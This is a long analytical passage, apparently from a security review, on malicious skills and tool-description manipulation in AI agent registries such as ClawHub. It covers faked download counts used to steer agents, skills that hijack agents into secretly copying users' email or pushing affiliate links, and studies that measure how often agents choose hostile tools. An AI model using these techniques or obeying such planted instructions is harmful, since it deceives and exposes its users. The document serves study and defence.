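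A fake download count moves a skill up the list, so more people see it, and reassures those who do. People who then install the skill add real downloads to the fake ones, so it can keep some of its advantage even after the fake downloads are deleted.

### How downloads entered the search score

According to Silverfort, the more downloads a skill has, the higher it ranks. But the May version of OpenClaw's *HTTP API* documentation describes downloads as a small term and a tie-breaker. The ranking it describes also uses how well a skill's text fits the meaning of the search and whether the search matches the skill's name. It says that a precise name match can beat a much more popular skill.

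Even a small term can decide the order, though. The blogger oolong-tea-2026, in *SDO*, read ClawHub's public code in March, the month in which Silverfort reported its flaw, and found a formula of this form:

score = fit of meaning + name match + 0.08 × ln(1 + downloads)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows more slowly as the count rises. Fit of meaning runs from 0 to about 1. In an invented example, someone searches for help with email and calendars. A genuine skill fits the request well and has 150 downloads, while an attacker's skill fits less well and has none. Neither gets points for its name.

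| Invented example | Fit of meaning | Downloads | Points from downloads | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine skill | 0.70 | 150 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Attacker's skill, honest count | 0.55 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Attacker's skill, faked count | 0.55 | 20,000 | 0.79 | 1.34 |

The worse match now wins comfortably. It would have taken the lead at about 1,000 downloads, and most of the 20,000 were unnecessary.

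The logarithm is meant to keep popular skills from crowding out everything else, and it does that well among honest publishers. Going from 100 downloads to 10,000 only doubles the points, from 0.37 to 0.74. But the protection depends on downloads being hard to get. Someone who can fake thousands in minutes, instead of spending months attracting users, can easily make up for the smaller gain from each download.

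By November, a newer version of OpenClaw's *HTTP API* documentation described popularity as "log-scaled and capped". If the cap in the example were 0.3 points, the genuine skill would score 1.00 and the attacker's 0.85, so the better match would win however many downloads the attacker faked. But a new genuine skill with the same fit and no downloads would score 0.70 and still lose to the attacker's.

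The cap also applies only to search. ClawHub can still list skills by downloads or stars, and O'Reilly complained in January that its website encouraged people to sort by popularity. A list sorted by downloads ranks skills by that count alone, so a false count can still move a skill up the list.

ClawHub's newer "trending" order may be harder to fake than download counts. It uses installations from the past seven days, and the November edition of OpenClaw's *ClawHub* explains that the installation program may report these when a user is logged in. Inflating that number would probably take accounts as well as repeated requests. But the registry loses some accuracy, because the count would miss everyone who installs without logging in or turns reporting off.

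### An agent that chose by score

When a user asks OpenClaw to find the best skill for a job, it searches ClawHub, and its language model chooses from the results using each skill's name, summary and score. The score takes downloads into account. In the format that OpenClaw documented in November, a search result includes the score but no separate download count, so the model can't tell whether a high score reflects a close match or popularity. A person looking at ClawHub can see the download count and decide how much it matters.

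Silverfort asked its own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for managing email and calendar tasks. The agent picked the planted skill and explained that it had the highest score.

This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often agents would choose the skill. Silverfort doesn't say which model the agent used or report a trial with the same skill before the faked downloads. The skill was built for email and calendars, so the agent might have chosen it anyway. The agent's explanation is some evidence that the score mattered, but a model's stated reason for a choice isn't always the real one. A better test would repeat the request many times with several models, changing only the download count. Researchers have run similar laboratory tests on tool descriptions.

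The agent's choice was understandable. Taking the highest-scoring result is sensible when the score measures quality, and the agent had no way to check whether this one did. A stronger model might read the skill's files first or compare publishers, but if its designers give it a ranked list and ask for the best item, the ranking will usually still influence its choice.

Silverfort also doesn't say how many of the 3,900 executions came from skills that agents picked and how many from skills that people picked. The evidence that people install a skill with a faked download count is therefore much stronger than the evidence that agents do so unprompted.

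The user might be able to stop a bad choice if OpenClaw asks before installing or running something. O'Reilly doubts this works for long. He told The Stack that the agent asked for permission so often that "by the tenth prompt, you're not reading anymore", and he compares the prompts to the cookie notices that people dismiss without a glance. A user who does read the prompt may ask the agent why it wants this skill, and the agent could answer, as it did for Silverfort, that the skill had the highest score.

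### Why a second flaw followed the first

Silverfort reported the flaw on March 16, 2026, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it in under 24 hours. O'Reilly had also found them responsive. He told 404 Media that Steinberger took the reports seriously and "immediately engaged", and he submitted some of the fixes himself. Steinberger publicly complained that people were treating a free hobby project like a large business, and wrote that most non-technical people should not install it yet.

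By March the counter was better protected than when O'Reilly described it. ClawHub's normal download route blocked anyone who made too many requests, and it counted at most one download of a skill per hour from each user or internet address. But a second route to the same counter had neither protection and required no authentication. The developers had apparently meant it for internal use but left it open to the public.

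The protections applied to only one of the two routes for changing the download count. A check at the counter itself would have covered both routes and any that the developers added later.

Of the two checks on the normal route, the hourly rule does more to prevent faked counts. The limits that OpenClaw published in November allow 1,200 downloads a minute from one address, so a single address could pass O'Reilly's 4,000 in less than four minutes. At one counted download an hour, it would need more than five months. The rule can also undercount downloads for honest publishers, because a whole office behind one address may count as a single user.

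Silverfort partly blames "vibe-coding", or letting AI write software with little human review, which it says produced nearly all of ClawHub's code. That could well have contributed, since a careful reviewer might have caught such a small mistake. But O'Reilly points out that every weakness he found had affected ordinary software for decades. Silverfort also has a plugin to promote, which has the agent's model inspect skills before installation.

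Even with the counter fixed, a high download count doesn't prove that a skill is safe, because most of the people who downloaded it probably never looked inside it. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* still lists stars and downloads among the things to check before installing a skill, along with the publisher's identity, the permissions the skill requires and the results of security scans.

### Running test code on strangers' machines

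Both demonstrations ran code on the computers of people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Those people had chosen to install a skill, or let an agent choose one, but they had agreed only to a decision aid or an email tool.

The argument for a live test is that its results are hard to dismiss. Developers in seven countries ran the skill after its download count was inflated, which showed that the counter bug mattered. The danger was also real, since Koi found malicious skills on ClawHub within weeks of O'Reilly's test.

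But O'Reilly had already made that point in January, within a few hours and with a harmless notice. Silverfort's test added a second flaw, more installations and a test of which skill an agent would choose. Silverfort could have reported the flaw without any installations, and it ran the agent test on its own agent, so only the higher installation count required strangers to install the skill.

Users of O'Reilly's skill learned at once what had happened. Silverfort's skill collected details about its users without their knowledge, and the company doesn't report telling them afterwards. Silverfort calls the collection "intentionally low-impact", which is fair compared with stealing passwords. But a username and a network name can identify an employee and their employer, which would help someone plan a more targeted attack.

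Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating their planted Reddit comments, at the price of results that say less about the live web.

A June version of OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* prohibits inflating downloads by automation and misleading users about what a listing does. Both tests would break these rules, which make no exception for research. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of PyPI, a much older registry, similarly bars automated inauthentic activity and code that hides what it does.

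Silverfort could have run a less intrusive test. The skill could have sent an empty signal to count executions, and the signal's IP address would have been enough to estimate the city. The network names presumably helped Silverfort recognise the public companies, but none of its published results depended on the usernames.

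## Malicious skills and how registries screen them

While O'Reilly and Silverfort were publishing test skills on ClawHub, criminals were publishing real malware there. They relied mainly on familiar names and a large number of uploads.

### The February wave on ClawHub

Of the 341 malicious skills that Koi found in early February 2026, 335 seemed to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Each skill looked like a useful tool and had professional documentation, with a "Prerequisites" section that included an instruction to install another program before using the skill. On Macs the program was AMOS, the infostealer that a shared ChatGPT conversation had spread in December. Both attacks depended on someone following an instruction to install something, but with a skill, the agent could follow it without the user ever reading it.

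The largest group, 111 skills, posed as cryptocurrency tools. Another 57 offered help with YouTube, and 29 used variants of ClawHub's name to catch people who mistyped it. By February 16 Koi had found 824 malicious skills, and the new disguises included fake security scanners.

The six skills outside the campaign worked differently. One posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

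Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* estimates that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first week of February behaved maliciously. More than half of those had a cryptocurrency theme. A few accounts published most of the malware. Bitdefender linked 199 malicious skills to one account, and VirusTotal (2026) identified 314 from another.

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a later figure from Cisco, the networking company, which said in March that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 skills, roughly 20% of the registry. That percentage is hard to reconcile with Koi's count. It implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, but ClawHub held over 10,700 when Koi counted 824 malicious ones, which is less than 8%. Cisco may have combined a newer count of malicious skills with an older count of the whole registry.

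### A study of two other registries

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for malicious skills on skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two registries that index public code on GitHub. Developers use both registries to find skills for coding agents such as Claude Code. The researchers collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps.

First, a program searched every skill's instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords, and a language model looked for manipulative instructions. This produced 4,287 candidates. Matching a pattern doesn't show that a skill is malicious, because a legitimate password manager also handles passwords. The researchers therefore ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake credentials and watched what it did. Of these, 762 did something suspicious,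 such as contacting an undocumented website. Two researchers then reviewed those 762 independently and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The confirmed rate is 157 ÷ 98,380 ≈ 0.0016, or 0.16%.

One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. Each imitated a different brand, in fields including finance and healthcare. The publisher changed the visible parts to suit the brand and reused the rest, so all 85 shared 26 identical lines, including a promise that the user's credentials would never leave the computer.

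The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Liu and colleagues treat the removals as independent confirmation that they had classified the skills correctly. The evidence is fairly weak, since a registry has little reason to keep a skill reported as malware.

### Why the estimates range from 0.16% to 17%

Two other studies give figures in between. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of ClawHub, judged 49 of 2,556 skills likely to be malicious. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned seven registries and confirmed 400 malicious skills by hand. OpenClaw published its own figures for ClawHub in June.

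| | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, February 16 | over 10,700 | 824 | under 8% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |
| OpenClaw, June | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues, January | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

Bitdefender isn't in the table because it gives no sample size for its 17%.

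Part of the gap comes from differences between the registries. ClawHub served a fashionable new agent that often had full control of its user's computer, and attackers deliberately published there. The registries in Liu and colleagues' study index whatever skills they find on GitHub, so their totals include huge numbers of ordinary developers' files. Timing also matters, because Liu and colleagues collected their skills in January, while Koi and Bitdefender examined ClawHub during an attack.

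Liu and colleagues also used a stricter definition than *ClawdPwned*, which counts skills that are "likely malicious". They counted a skill only if they observed it misbehaving and the abuse looked intentional.

Their method missed some attacks because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. They rechecked 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session to work. If the same share held for all the unconfirmed candidates, there would be about 80 more malicious skills, and the rate would rise to 0.24%. Another 93% of the rechecked skills contained code that runs only under a condition the test never met. The study doesn't establish how much of that code was harmful. Even if all 4,287 candidates were malicious, the rate would be 4.4%, so the strict definition and short test can't explain the whole difference from Koi's 11.9% unless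 the first search missed many malicious skills.

Bulk publishing by single attackers probably explains most of the difference between Koi's 12% and Liu and colleagues' 0.16%. Without ClawHavoc, the most prolific attacker in Koi's count, 6 of 2,522 skills were malicious, or 0.24%. Without the brand imitator, the most prolific in Liu and colleagues' count, the rate falls to 0.07%.

OpenClaw's June figure comes from a registry that had been blocking and removing malicious skills for months, so it doesn't show how many attackers tried to publish. None of these percentages measures the danger to users either, because each counts all skills equally, regardless of popularity.

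### Skills that steal and skills that redirect the agent

Liu and colleagues found two main types of malicious skill. The first, which they call "data thieves", includes 110 skills that download and run outside code. Most also collect passwords or access keys. Apart from how they reach the computer, they resemble ordinary malware.

The other type, "agent hijackers", uses written instructions to change what the agent does. The study found only 16 of these. One email skill told the agent to send a hidden copy of every message to the attacker and not to tell the user. A skill for the messaging service Slack barred the agent from asking its user questions. Another posed as a safety tool that would keep the agent truthful, but overrode its safety rules.

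Liu and colleagues conclude that skills that steal data and skills that hijack the agent follow distinct strategies, and only eight skills combined the two. But at least 75 of the 110 data-stealing skills came from one attacker, the brand imitator, so the contrast partly reflects that attacker's template.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, found even fewer skills that hijack the agent. Of 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub, 12 (1.7%) targeted the agent's goals, identity or instructions. One rewrote the agent's stated purpose so that the agent would serve the attacker's project and spread it to other agents. Most of the other 691 delivered malware through a fake prerequisite, as ClawHavoc did.

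A skill that hijacks an agent exploits trust more directly than one that steals data. The user trusts the agent to act for them, and the agent treats the skill as instructions for doing its job. A person who read the email skill's instructions would probably refuse to follow them.

### A financial adviser with paid links

In June 2026, Unit 42 described five harmful skills it had found on ClawHub between February and May. One offered people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore advice on banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money transfers.

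The skill required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question. The agent always had to use the affiliate links in the list, which pay a commission to whoever referred the customer. The publisher could change the list at any time without updating the skill, so the agent might recommend a different bank the next day.

This skill manipulated the agent's advice. In ordinary affiliate fraud, someone diverts the commission on a product the customer has already chosen. This skill's publisher also influenced the choice, and the agent presented the recommendation as its own judgement. Even without stealing any passwords, the skill could lead the user to open an account at whichever bank paid the publisher most.

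Someone who asks an agent which broker to use sees only the answer, though they could have read the instruction about links in the skill's text. Earning commission doesn't make a recommendation dishonest, and many comparison websites do it. Unit 42 notes that the website supplying the list had appeared in earlier malware campaigns. It doesn't report how many people followed the advice, or whether the products were worse than the alternatives.

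Another of the five skills had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. The operator then bought a new token at the lowest price before giving the agents any. Some harmful skills, including these five, have passed registries' screening. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

### How ClawHub's screening developed

OpenClaw responded to the February attacks by adding scans to ClawHub from VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs. VirusTotal also uses a language model to analyse the whole skill and summarise what it does. ClawHub approves skills that the model classifies as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. ClawHub repeats the check every day in case a benign skill has become malicious.

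OpenClaw said at the time that this was "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary language doesn't look like a virus. It also made O'Reilly its lead security adviser.

ClawHub also developed ClawScan, which uses OpenAI's Codex agent to look for the risks on OWASP's agentic list. Since June 1, ClawScan has also used NVIDIA's SkillSpector, a scanner that checks, among other things, whether a skill's behaviour matches its stated purpose. Codex reviews the results from SkillSpector, VirusTotal and a program that searches for dangerous code, along with the skill's history, and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

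Each skill now comes with a card that shows who published it, what it can do and what ClawScan found. ClawHub verifies this information itself. Previously, users and agents relied largely on the publisher's description.

OpenClaw reported that the three scanners "barely overlap at all", though it had expected them to agree on most skills. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the 67,453 skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the code search 6.6%. OpenClaw found that of the skills flagged by at least one of VirusTotal and SkillSpector, 9.4% were flagged by both.

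That measure exaggerates the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged over six times as many skills as VirusTotal, so the result couldn't have exceeded 0.16 even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did. SkillSpector flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged and 79% of those that the code search found. VirusTotal and the code search do differ, since VirusTotal flagged only 13% of the skills that the code search found.

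SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills but only 14 of the 206 that ClawScan rated malicious. OpenClaw explains that SkillSpector looks for risky abilities and instructions, which many legitimate skills have, while VirusTotal recognises malware. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206, but Codex was given VirusTotal's results before it rated the skills, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that either was right. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), the paper about this data, stresses that the dataset is "not a malware corpus".

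ClawScan rated 25,504 skills (38%) suspicious. People may start to ignore a warning that appears on more than a third of listings, as O'Reilly says they do with an agent's permission prompts.

### Independent tests of the scanners

To measure a scanner's accuracy, researchers need skills already known to be malicious or harmless. Guo and colleagues assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones and tested 12 scanner set-ups on them. The malicious set consisted of the 703 real skills from ClawHub, 27 samples from scanners' own test files, and 3,214 skills that a language model wrote to cover a wide range of attacks.

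The scanner from the software company Sentry had the best overall score when run in full mode. It caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the harmless ones, or 23%. The table shows four other scanners, two of which use a language model to judge what a skill is for.

| | All malicious skills caught | Real ones caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
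| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

VirusTotal's results look excellent on the real skills but poor on the full set. The real skills favored VirusTotal because 87% of them delivered malware and two accounts had published 81% of them. It caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials directly. It had probably analyzed many of these skills before, since in February it analyzed 314 from one account.

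VirusTotal's true rate of false alarms may also be higher than the study measured. Guo and colleagues took their harmless skills from the most downloaded ones on ClawHub that had passed its screening. That screening included VirusTotal, so the set probably contained few skills that VirusTotal would flag.

The artificial skills in the full set cover many types of attack in roughly equal numbers, while real attackers have favoured a few. For attacks made of written instructions, Guo and colleagues also accepted skills that the test agent recognised as a trick and refused, so some of the "malicious" skills didn't work on that agent. The 21.6% figure shows that VirusTotal has large gaps, but it isn't an estimate of the share of real attacks that would get past VirusTotal.

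If a registry received 100,000 skills and 300 were malicious, close to ClawHub's rate in June, Sentry's scanner would catch 295 of them at the rates in this test. It would also flag about 23,400 harmless skills, so only about one flagged skill in 80 would be malicious. VirusTotal, at its rate for real skills, would catch 264 and flag about 100 harmless ones. A registry could reasonably block whatever VirusTotal flags as malicious, but blocking everything that Sentry's scanner flags would remove nearly a quarter of the catalogue. ClawHub faces the same problem with SkillSpector and treats its findings as advice.

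Newer scanners do somewhat better in their developers' own tests. Ou and colleagues built one that runs on small language models, so a company can check a skill without sending it to an outside service. They report an F1 score of 0.905 on Guo and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 0.886 for Sentry's scanner in the original test. F1 combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that are correct, with 1 being a perfect score. The new scanner scored 0.807 on a benchmark built from the real malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

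Wang and colleagues' scanner scored 0.93 on a set of 200 skills, where it wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. When they ran it on 150,108 skills, it flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of them. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 7,500, so the harmless skills in the small test were presumably harder to judge than most. Nobody manually checked the roughly 149,500 skills it passed, so the number of attacks it missed is unknown.

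### Changes since June 2026

Manifold Security found that 23 of 1,508 skills on ClawHub had names beginning with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/" although outsiders had published them. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) calls this scope squatting. Manifold found no malicious code in the skills, but their official-looking names would have helped an attacker who added some later. ClawHub then tightened its naming rules on June 17. According to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, an AI-generated Chinese news brief, ClawHub removed all 23 skills by June 19 and set up a process for companies to claim their brand names.

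Attackers have since used that kind of delay elsewhere. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covered research by Zenity Labs on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. Some people may have downloaded a skill while it was still harmless, and download counts can be faked, so the figure isn't a count of victims.

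Another campaign has offered "improved" copies of popular skills for coding agents since July. The copies install an infostealer on Windows. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the original account is gone, but the security company AIR Security still found the malware in 487 public code repositories on November 26. Of these, 413 were forks, copies that GitHub users make with one click. Another 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen access key to add the malware to them.

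Removing a malicious skill from a registry does not remove copies held elsewhere. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.43 million skills and found copies of a known malicious ClawHub skill in someone else's repository. Koi had listed that skill in February among those with names resembling ClawHub's. Jia and colleagues also found that about 9% of skills depend on other skills, so a user who installs one may also get work from several publishers they did not choose.

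## Experiments on tool descriptions written to be chosen

A publisher can also try to get an agent to choose its tool through wording alone, since the agent knows little about a tool beyond what its publisher has written. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, call a tool's description "entirely decoupled from its actual functionality".

An agent choosing between unfamiliar tools often has only their descriptions to go on, whereas a shopper who distrusts an advert can read reviews or return the product. The agent also may not learn from a bad choice. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, point out that an agent sees only the message a tool returns, so a malicious tool can do the job, do something harmful as well, and mention only the job.

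### The short list and the pick

An agent with a large tool library picks from a short list drawn up by a search program, so the chance that it uses a particular tool is:

P(use) = P(on the short list) × P(picked, given that it is on the short list)

Suppose five tools do the same job equally well, all five always reach the short list, and the model has no preference. The agent uses each of them 20% of the time. If one publisher then writes a more persuasive description and the model picks that tool 60% of the time, the other four share the remaining 40%, or 10% each, although none of them got worse.

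The persuasive text might match users' requests less closely than the old text did. If the tool now reaches the short list only half the time, the agent uses it 0.5 × 0.60 = 30% of the time. That is still more than an equal share, but half the 60% it would get if it always reached the short list.

### Two copies of the same tool

In 2024, Nestaas and colleagues showed that text on web pages and in the documentation of plugins, an early form of tool, could steer what language models recommended or used. Faghih and colleagues then isolated the effect of the tool description. For each of 258 requests from a standard test of tool use, all with one suitable tool, they offered the model two copies of that tool with different descriptions. They ran every pair in both orders, making 516 cases.

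The order of the two copies strongly affects which one a model uses. When both had the same description, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, never used the second.

With several edits combined, GPT-4.1 used the edited copy in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%. Qwen2.5-7B used the edited copy in 69.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%. Adding a single sentence was enough to make both models use the edited copy more than seven times as often as the original.

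Faghih and colleagues also compared ten models on 1,316 cases. On average, the models used the copy with one such addition in 81.8% of cases and the original in 7.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before answering, was no more resistant. It used the edited copy in 87.2% of cases and never used the original. Other edits worked on some models and hardly affected others.

Users would have lost nothing in these tests, because both copies did the same thing. GPT-4.1 completed about as many requests with the edited descriptions as without them. But the publisher of the edited copy got nearly all the traffic, which is worth money if each call earns a fee, and worth more if the copy also steals data.

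### One hostile tool among thousands

In those tests, the model was always shown both copies. Shi and colleagues also tested whether an attacker's tool could get onto the short list, using an attack they call ToolHijacker. They used two libraries, of 199 and 9,650 tools, with seven tasks for each library and 100 wordings of each task. They tested eight models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

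For each task, the researchers added one malicious tool to the library. They wrote its description without access to the library, the search program or the model under attack. Without the malicious tool, the models chose a suitable tool in 87% to 100% of cases. With it, they chose the malicious one in 70% to 100%, depending on the model, the library and which of two versions of the attack the researchers used.

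With GPT-4o and the larger library, one version put the malicious tool on the short list in 95.1% of cases, and the agent chose it in 85.1% of all cases. So once the tool was on the list, GPT-4o picked it about 89% of the time (85.1/95.1).

The malicious description had one part meant for the search program and another meant for the model. Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately on one task with GPT-4o. The last column follows from the other two.

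| Text in the description | On the short list | Chosen overall | Picked once on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Only the part for the search program | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Only the part for the model | 65% | 63% | 97% |

A description written only to match the request always reached the short list of five tools, but GPT-4o picked it less often than the 20% expected from random choice. A description containing only persuasive text missed the short list about a third of the time, so the model never saw it. Cruder attacks that ordered the model to choose a tool succeeded against GPT-4o in at most 32% of cases, mainly because the search program seldom put their descriptions on the short list.

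### Tools that ask for personal details

Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, also measured what personal details agents disclosed after choosing a malicious tool. They simulated ten settings, including portfolio management and IT operations. Each agent had an invented user's personal details and instructions not to disclose them. The malicious tool listed those details as inputs.

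The paper's main success rate, 81% to 95%, applies to an attacker who knows the agent's field and the tools it already has. The table also shows the rates for an attacker who knows neither, and for one who knows both but only asks a language model to write an appealing tool.

| How often the agent used the malicious tool | Knows field and tools | Knows neither | Knows both, simple request |
|---|---|---|---|
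| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 83.1% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 76.6% | 90.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.5% | 39.0% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 23.1% | 72.4% |

Knowing the target made a large difference for two of the models. The elaborate method succeeded only 4 to 12 percentage points more often than the simple request, so an attacker without much skill would do nearly as well. The main results don't include an ordinary description of the same tool, which makes it hard to say how much of the success came from the wording.

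Agents that called the tool handed over nearly all the details it asked for, despite their instructions. They also finished the user's task in 86% to almost 100% of cases, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

### Five competing services

In *ToolTweak* (2025), Sneh, Yan and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the example of five equal tools. They chose ten tasks, such as weather forecasts and email validation, with five real services for each, and wrote 100 requests per task. They then changed the name and description of one service at a time and tested six models.

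Before the changes, the average service got 19% to 20% of the calls. Afterwards, its share ranged from 34% with Llama 3.1 8B to 82% with DeepSeek Chat. These averages slightly overstate the attack's effect, because the researchers tried up to ten versions for each service and kept the best result. The attacker could also see competitors' descriptions and a sample of users' requests. Without that information, the service's share reached about 60% rather than 80%.

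Tailoring the text to each service mostly didn't help. Sneh and colleagues also tried a few fixed sentences, based on those of Faghih and colleagues, and these did better than the tailored text on five of the six models. On Grok 3 Mini, tools received 89.5% of the calls with the fixed sentences and 50.7% with the tailored text.

Names also affected success rates, which were very different for two identical tools whose names differed only in a final number. Faghih and colleagues had labelled their two copies with numbers, so some of the preference for the first copy may have come from its name.

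### Tests on newer models

Most of these models are now old. In October 2026, Dai and colleagues repeated two of the attacks on newer models, which chose from ten tools, and added an attack of their own. They developed the descriptions by testing them only on Llama 3.3 70B, not on the newer models. Each cell gives the results on two sets of tasks.

| Malicious tool chosen | GPT-5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
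| ToolHijacker | 81% and 89% | 72% and 62% |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | 67% and 64% | 74% and 51% |
| Dai and colleagues' attack | 92% and 90% | 75% and 75% |

Giving the agent more tools to choose from offered only modest protection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the success rate of Dai and colleagues' attack fell from about 88% to 80% when the number of tools doubled to 20. With three malicious tools instead of one, the agent chose a malicious tool 95% of the time.

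A November study, *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026), found that persuasion alone had much less effect. The researchers gave five models a genuine tool for fetching and storing a dataset, and an impostor from another server. They varied the impostor's name, description and inputs, and ran 50 trials of each combination. The figures in brackets show how often the model asked the user which tool to use.

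| Impostor chosen | Persuasive description only | Persuasive description, suitable inputs | Same name and description, suitable inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 4% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% (22%) | 6% (94%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 42% (56%) | 84% (16%) |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 50% | 100% |

In the first two columns, the impostor tool had a name unrelated to the task, which a real attacker would avoid. That probably explains much of the gap between these results and those of Dai and colleagues. Even so, praise in the description did not get any of the models to choose a tool that plainly couldn't do the job.

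The last column is odd because three models picked the impostor every time, while a model choosing at random between two tools that look the same would pick it half the time. The order of the tools may explain this, since order strongly affected the models in Faghih and colleagues' test. Anbiaee and colleagues don't describe varying the order.

Claude tended to ask the user which tool to use. This was the best response available, since nothing in the names or descriptions showed which tool was genuine. The researchers count these questions as unresolved cases rather than successes for the attacker, which seems right, because the user may not know the answer either. When the impostors copied the genuine tool's name and description but had unsuitable inputs, increasing their number from one to ten raised GPT-5.4's error rate from 0% to 34%. The share of trials in which Claude asked rose from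 22% to 100%.

### A lower bound on accuracy

A success rate describes only one attack, so Yeon and colleagues set out to estimate a lower bound on an agent's accuracy against an attacker who keeps adapting. Each trial starts with a random request and a pool of 300 tools, from which the search program lists ten. A simulated attacker adds five tools, sees which tool the agent picks, and rewrites its own tools for the next round. A trial lasts up to ten rounds, and the agent passes only if it picks a suitable tool in every round.

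The researchers treat the trials as tosses of a biased coin whose true success rate, p, nobody knows. From k successes in n trials, a standard method (Clopper–Pearson) gives a range that would contain p in at least 95% of repeated experiments. The bound is the lower end of that range. If k is above zero, it is the value of p that satisfies:

P(k or more successes in n trials) = 0.025

An agent that succeeds in 40 of 100 trials has an observed accuracy of 40% and a lower bound of about 30%. With 400 successes in 1,000 trials, the lower bound rises to about 37%, because chance affects the observed accuracy less when there are more trials.

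The bound holds for requests and attackers like the simulated ones. A cleverer attacker could push accuracy below it, so Yeon and colleagues overstate its scope when they describe it as covering "worst-case performance". A low bound also doesn't prove that an agent is bad, because an agent that fails its only trial has a bound of zero. The upper end of the range is better evidence of weakness. For an agent that fails all of 100 trials, it is 3.6%.

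The rule about rounds also makes the test severe. An agent with an independent 90% chance of resisting each round would resist all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). This is fair if attackers can test versions in private and publish one that works reliably, but too harsh if a version that worked once usually fails the next time.

Yeon and colleagues report results for four small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Two attacks pushed the bound close to zero after ten rounds. One used deceptive descriptions, and the other filled the short list of tools with near-copies, which removed the right tool from the list in 91% of cases.

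They also tested how much a perfect search program would help, by forcing the right tool onto every short list.

| | Accuracy without hostile tools | Lower bound with hostile tools |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 91% | 28% |
| Right tool always on the list | 98% | 44% |

The gap between 91% and 28% somewhat overstates the damage, because it compares a measured accuracy with a cautious lower bound. But a perfect short list recovered only 16 of the 63 points, and most of the remaining loss came from the model choosing the wrong tool from that list.

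### Defences the researchers tried

Shi and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign, two ways of training models to ignore commands in outside text. Neither stopped ToolHijacker, and one version of the attack succeeded in 99.7% of cases against StruQ. In the conference version of the paper, they report that two detectors designed to find injected instructions were also inadequate.

A filter for text that is hard for a language model to predict missed 86% of the descriptions from one version of ToolHijacker (presumably six of seven, since there was one description for each of seven tasks) and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest ones. Sneh and colleagues had the same trouble with this kind of filter as the researchers who planted Reddit comments, because the manipulated descriptions were, on average, easier to predict than the originals. The manipulated descriptions were also much longer,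 and a filter that used both properties might work better.

Mo and colleagues added safety rules to the agent's instructions. The rules cut the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points when the attacker knew the target, and by 6 to 22 points when the attacker didn't. Rewriting the user's request before the agent saw it had little effect, which is unsurprising because the manipulation is in the tool's description. According to the conference abstract of *Attractive Metadata Attack*, a separate auditor didn't stop the attack either.

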